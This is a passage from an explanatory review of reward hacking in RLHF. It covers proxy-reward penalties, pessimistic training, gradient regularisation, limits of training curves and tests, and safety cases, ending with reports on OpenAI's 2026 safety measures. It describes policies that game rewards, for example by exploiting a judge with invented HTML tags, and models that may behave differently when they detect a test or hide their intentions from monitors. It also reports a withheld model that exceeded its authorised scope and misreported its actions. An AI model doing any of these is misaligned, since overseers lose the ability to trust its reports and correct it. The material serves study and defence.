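Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated control tasks and one RLHF task. In the traffic task, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, the true reward is short commuting times, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy without a penalty blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing but stranded everyone on the ramps. In the glucose task, the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin for simulated diabetic patients. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy.

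According to the theory, training should penalise the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters. Ordinary RLHF instead penalises differences between the two policies' choices of action in each situation. When actions have lasting effects, these differences can be small even though the occupancy measures differ greatly. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

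The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
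| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and training with a penalty on occupancy did better than the base policy. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, but a developer who could not observe the true reward would not know which strength was best.

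The RLHF experiment provides the weakest evidence of the five. In this set-up, a chatbot's reply does not affect the situations it faces later, so occupancy and action penalties coincide. Chi-squared beats KL by only 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

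The occupancy results may matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For tasks where actions affect later situations, *Correlated Proxies* proves that nearly all penalties on action choices alone fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

The conditions so far take the reward model as given. But finite comparison data leave many reward models plausible, and these can disagree widely about responses that the data barely cover. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that evaluates each policy with an adversarially chosen reward model, one that fits the comparisons well but gives that policy a low score, instead of choosing one reward model and optimising against it.

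The guarantee rests on an argument common to pessimistic methods:

1. If the true reward is among the plausible models, a policy's pessimistic score cannot be much higher than its true value.
2. The algorithm picks the policy with the best pessimistic score, so that score is at least as high as any comparison policy's.
3. If the data cover the comparison policy well, the plausible models nearly agree about it, and its pessimistic score is close to its true value.
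4. The chosen policy's true value is therefore not much below the comparison policy's.

With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order

$$C^2\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{N}}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy (larger is worse) and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the complexity of the set of reward models. If we ignore constants, a complexity of 100, a million comparisons and $C=2$ give a shortfall of 0.04. With $C=10$ it is 1. Doubling $C$ requires sixteen times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

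Unlike a uniform error bound, this result allows the reward model to be badly wrong about some responses. In the three-response example, the data cover A well, so the algorithm should do almost as well as always giving A, even if the comparisons contain little information about C. But a policy whose average utility falls short by 0.04 could still give C in about one response in 275. And pessimism helps only when the data leave C's score uncertain. If raters have compared C with A many times and preferred C, every plausible reward model gives C a high score. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that raters choose according to the true reward.

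Liu and colleagues show that, in practice, the method amounts to adding an imitation term to DPO, so that the policy also learns to reproduce responses such as the preferred ones in the data. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. DPO minimises its loss as soon as the policy never gives the second response, however the policy divides its probability between the other two. The policy could therefore give the worst response half the time and still be optimal. Adding the imitation term makes the policy favour the best response. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the modified method consistently did better than DPO.

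Like the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimisation, this guarantee depends on coverage of a good policy. Developers can improve that coverage by collecting comparisons of good responses. But the theorem describes the solution of the adversarial problem, and training a neural network may not reach that solution even when the loss has levelled off.

### Are flat optima more trustworthy?

Perhaps the place where training converges carries some information by itself. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the learned reward, where a small change to a response produces a large change in its score. They propose gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective:

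$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

The theoretical case has three parts. Researchers already knew that penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat maxima, where moderate changes to the parameters hardly lower the objective. If the learned reward is smooth and the policy adds normally distributed noise to a chosen action, a flat maximum also means that the policy rarely produces sharp pairs, meaning two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose learned rewards differ by more than $K$. Finally, suppose that true utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that $K>L\delta$. A sharp pair must then involve an error, and the reward model's excess prediction loss on the policy's responses is at least

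$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

If 10% of pairs are sharp with $K=2$ and $L\delta=0.1$, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

This shows that sharpness implies error, but a flat region can also be inaccurate, because a reward model can be smoothly and consistently wrong. Ackermann and colleagues do not rule out convergence to flat but incorrect regions. They warn that gradient regularisation could then even cause reward hacking, and that monitoring the gradient norm could be misleading, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

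However, it is easy to construct. In the three-response example with one logit per response and no KL penalty, a policy that almost always gives C earns nearly the maximum learned reward of 3, and its gradient is almost zero. The regularised objective above is therefore highest for such policies, whatever $\gamma$ is.

The theory also assumes continuous actions, and there is no obvious way to define the distance between two texts, so the experiments are better evidence for language models. In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia 1B, with the periodic reference resets described earlier. After each reset the gradient norm jumped and then declined, mostly after the reward had stopped rising. The reward model's errors on the policy's responses declined along with the gradient norm. The final model beat the reference summaries 78.1%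 of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty. Three of the four models tested improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

Explicit gradient regularisation, without any KL penalty, did even better on harder tests. On the AlpacaFarm instruction data, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a policy that exploited its biases would still have scored well. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because every question has a known answer. There, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of test problems before training. After training against a language-model judge, it solved 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In the smaller model of the same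 family, Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as it began to do so.

So a rising gradient norm seems to be a useful warning, at least for small models and crude hacks of this type. A falling norm is weak evidence that the policy is not hacking the reward model, because the norm could fall whether the policy has found good answers or a broad class of answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

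### What training curves can show

Developers routinely log the learned reward, the KL divergence, the loss and the gradient norm, none of which depends on true utility. In the example where C initially makes up one response in 10,000, lowering $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the learned reward slightly and increases the divergence from 0.06 to 0.12 nats, although true utility has already begun to fall. If C's true utility had matched its learned reward, the logged reward and divergence would have been the same, but true utility would have risen.

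A developer could limit KL divergence based on where earlier models began to get worse. Gao and colleagues found patterns regular enough to make this reasonable for similar policies and reward models. But finding the limit requires measuring true reward, or using a gold reward model as a proxy, and the limit may not hold for a more capable policy.

Training curves can also look normal when the code is wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open library for training language models. When correcting the KL estimate in GRPO, TRL used a ratio averaged over the whole sequence instead of a separate ratio for each token. The loss still fell and the policy appeared to improve, but the gradients were wrong throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. The account comes from a preprint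 by an independent researcher, but it is consistent with what Shah and colleagues found about KL estimators. Their method of comparing the software's gradient with an exact one in a tiny model would be a sensible routine check.

Training curves remain useful for finding failures. A sudden jump in reward, a KL divergence that keeps growing or an unstable loss gives developers good reason to investigate. But the absence of these signs is not evidence that true utility has risen.

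### What independent tests add and miss

When the finished policy is tested, people or other systems judge its responses without using the learned reward, so the tests provide evidence that the curves lack. They can also yield the kind of certificate described at the start, a limit $\delta$ on the probability of serious harm. If a policy gives no harmful response to $n$ randomly drawn prompts, the harm rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

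This certificate assumes that the test prompts come from the deployment distribution, that the policy is fixed before testing, and that the graders recognise harm. It requires no assumption about the reward model, the KL penalty or convergence.

Graders who miss a share $g$ of harmful responses raise the limit by a factor of $1/(1-g)$. If they miss half, 3,000 clean tests show only that the rate is below one in 500. This is a serious concern for responses like C, because graders who resemble the raters who found C persuasive may also miss it. If they miss it 88% of the time, the factor is about 8. Tests are most informative when they check an answer's substance in a way the raters could not, for instance by having a doctor review medical advice.

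Repeated testing also weakens the result. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a model and testing each version on 3,000 fresh prompts, and every version has a harm rate of one in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 20 versions the chance that at least one has passed is 64%.

Developers can get more from a limited number of expert judgements by choosing which responses the experts see. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who collects expert labels, uses them to correct a cheap judge, and then optimises a policy against the corrected judge. With $r$ now the corrected reward and $u$ the experts' reward, and with $\beta$ as defined in the RLHF objective, the loss in the true regularised objective is at most

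$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C_\rho\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(u-r)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled responses, and $C_\rho$ is the largest density ratio between $\rho$ and any policy that lies between the optimum for $r$ and the optimum for $u$. A small correction error is therefore reassuring only if the experts labelled the kinds of response that optimisation will favour.

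Responses from the base model usually fail that test. In a simplified example, 1,000 different bad outputs together make up 1% of the base model's responses. Labelling around 187,000 of those responses would still miss about 150 of the bad outputs on average, and strong optimisation could exploit them. About 20,000 labels would be enough to find all 1,000 with 95% confidence if the developer drew the responses from what the paper calls the envelope, which concentrates on outputs that some plausible reward would make common. One way to sample from the envelope is to optimise against the uncorrected judge first and then draw from the resulting policy, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

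Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking in writing clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy, while labels on base-model responses did not. The method assumes that the experts' reward is not too far from the judge's, which developers typically cannot verify. To find out how the judge fails, developers also have to train a policy that may behave badly, so they would have to keep it away from users.

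### Safety cases for training

Since no single test or theorem covers all five steps of the inference, some developers have turned to safety cases, which combine many kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

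On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

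Several of the recommendations address failures described above. They call on developers to find and repair training environments that reward cheating, adjust graders to penalise it, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave perfectly on every test prompt and differently elsewhere, like the policy in the two-prompt example. The Indian Express also reports a recommendation to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to hide their intentions from monitors.

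In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 adds that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI plans to pause the affected training. None of the safeguards in either account depends on whether training has converged.

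The same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. It did better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between the two. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

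OpenAI has not published the training objective, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a KL penalty or a learned reward, or whether training had converged. The episode is therefore not a test of KL-regularised RLHF, but it does show that a leading developer based a release decision on how the model behaved in tests, and that a more persistent model was less reliable in other ways in those tests.

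OpenAI has since made the approach more formal. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among its examples of holding back. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes, monitoring and cutting models off from the live internet. These measures limit the damage a badly aligned policy can do, so the safety case depends less on claims about what training achieved.

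On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the suggested common measures is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity directly measures success at optimisation, and the proposal appears to use it to track how capable models have become and so to decide when developers must produce more evidence of safety.
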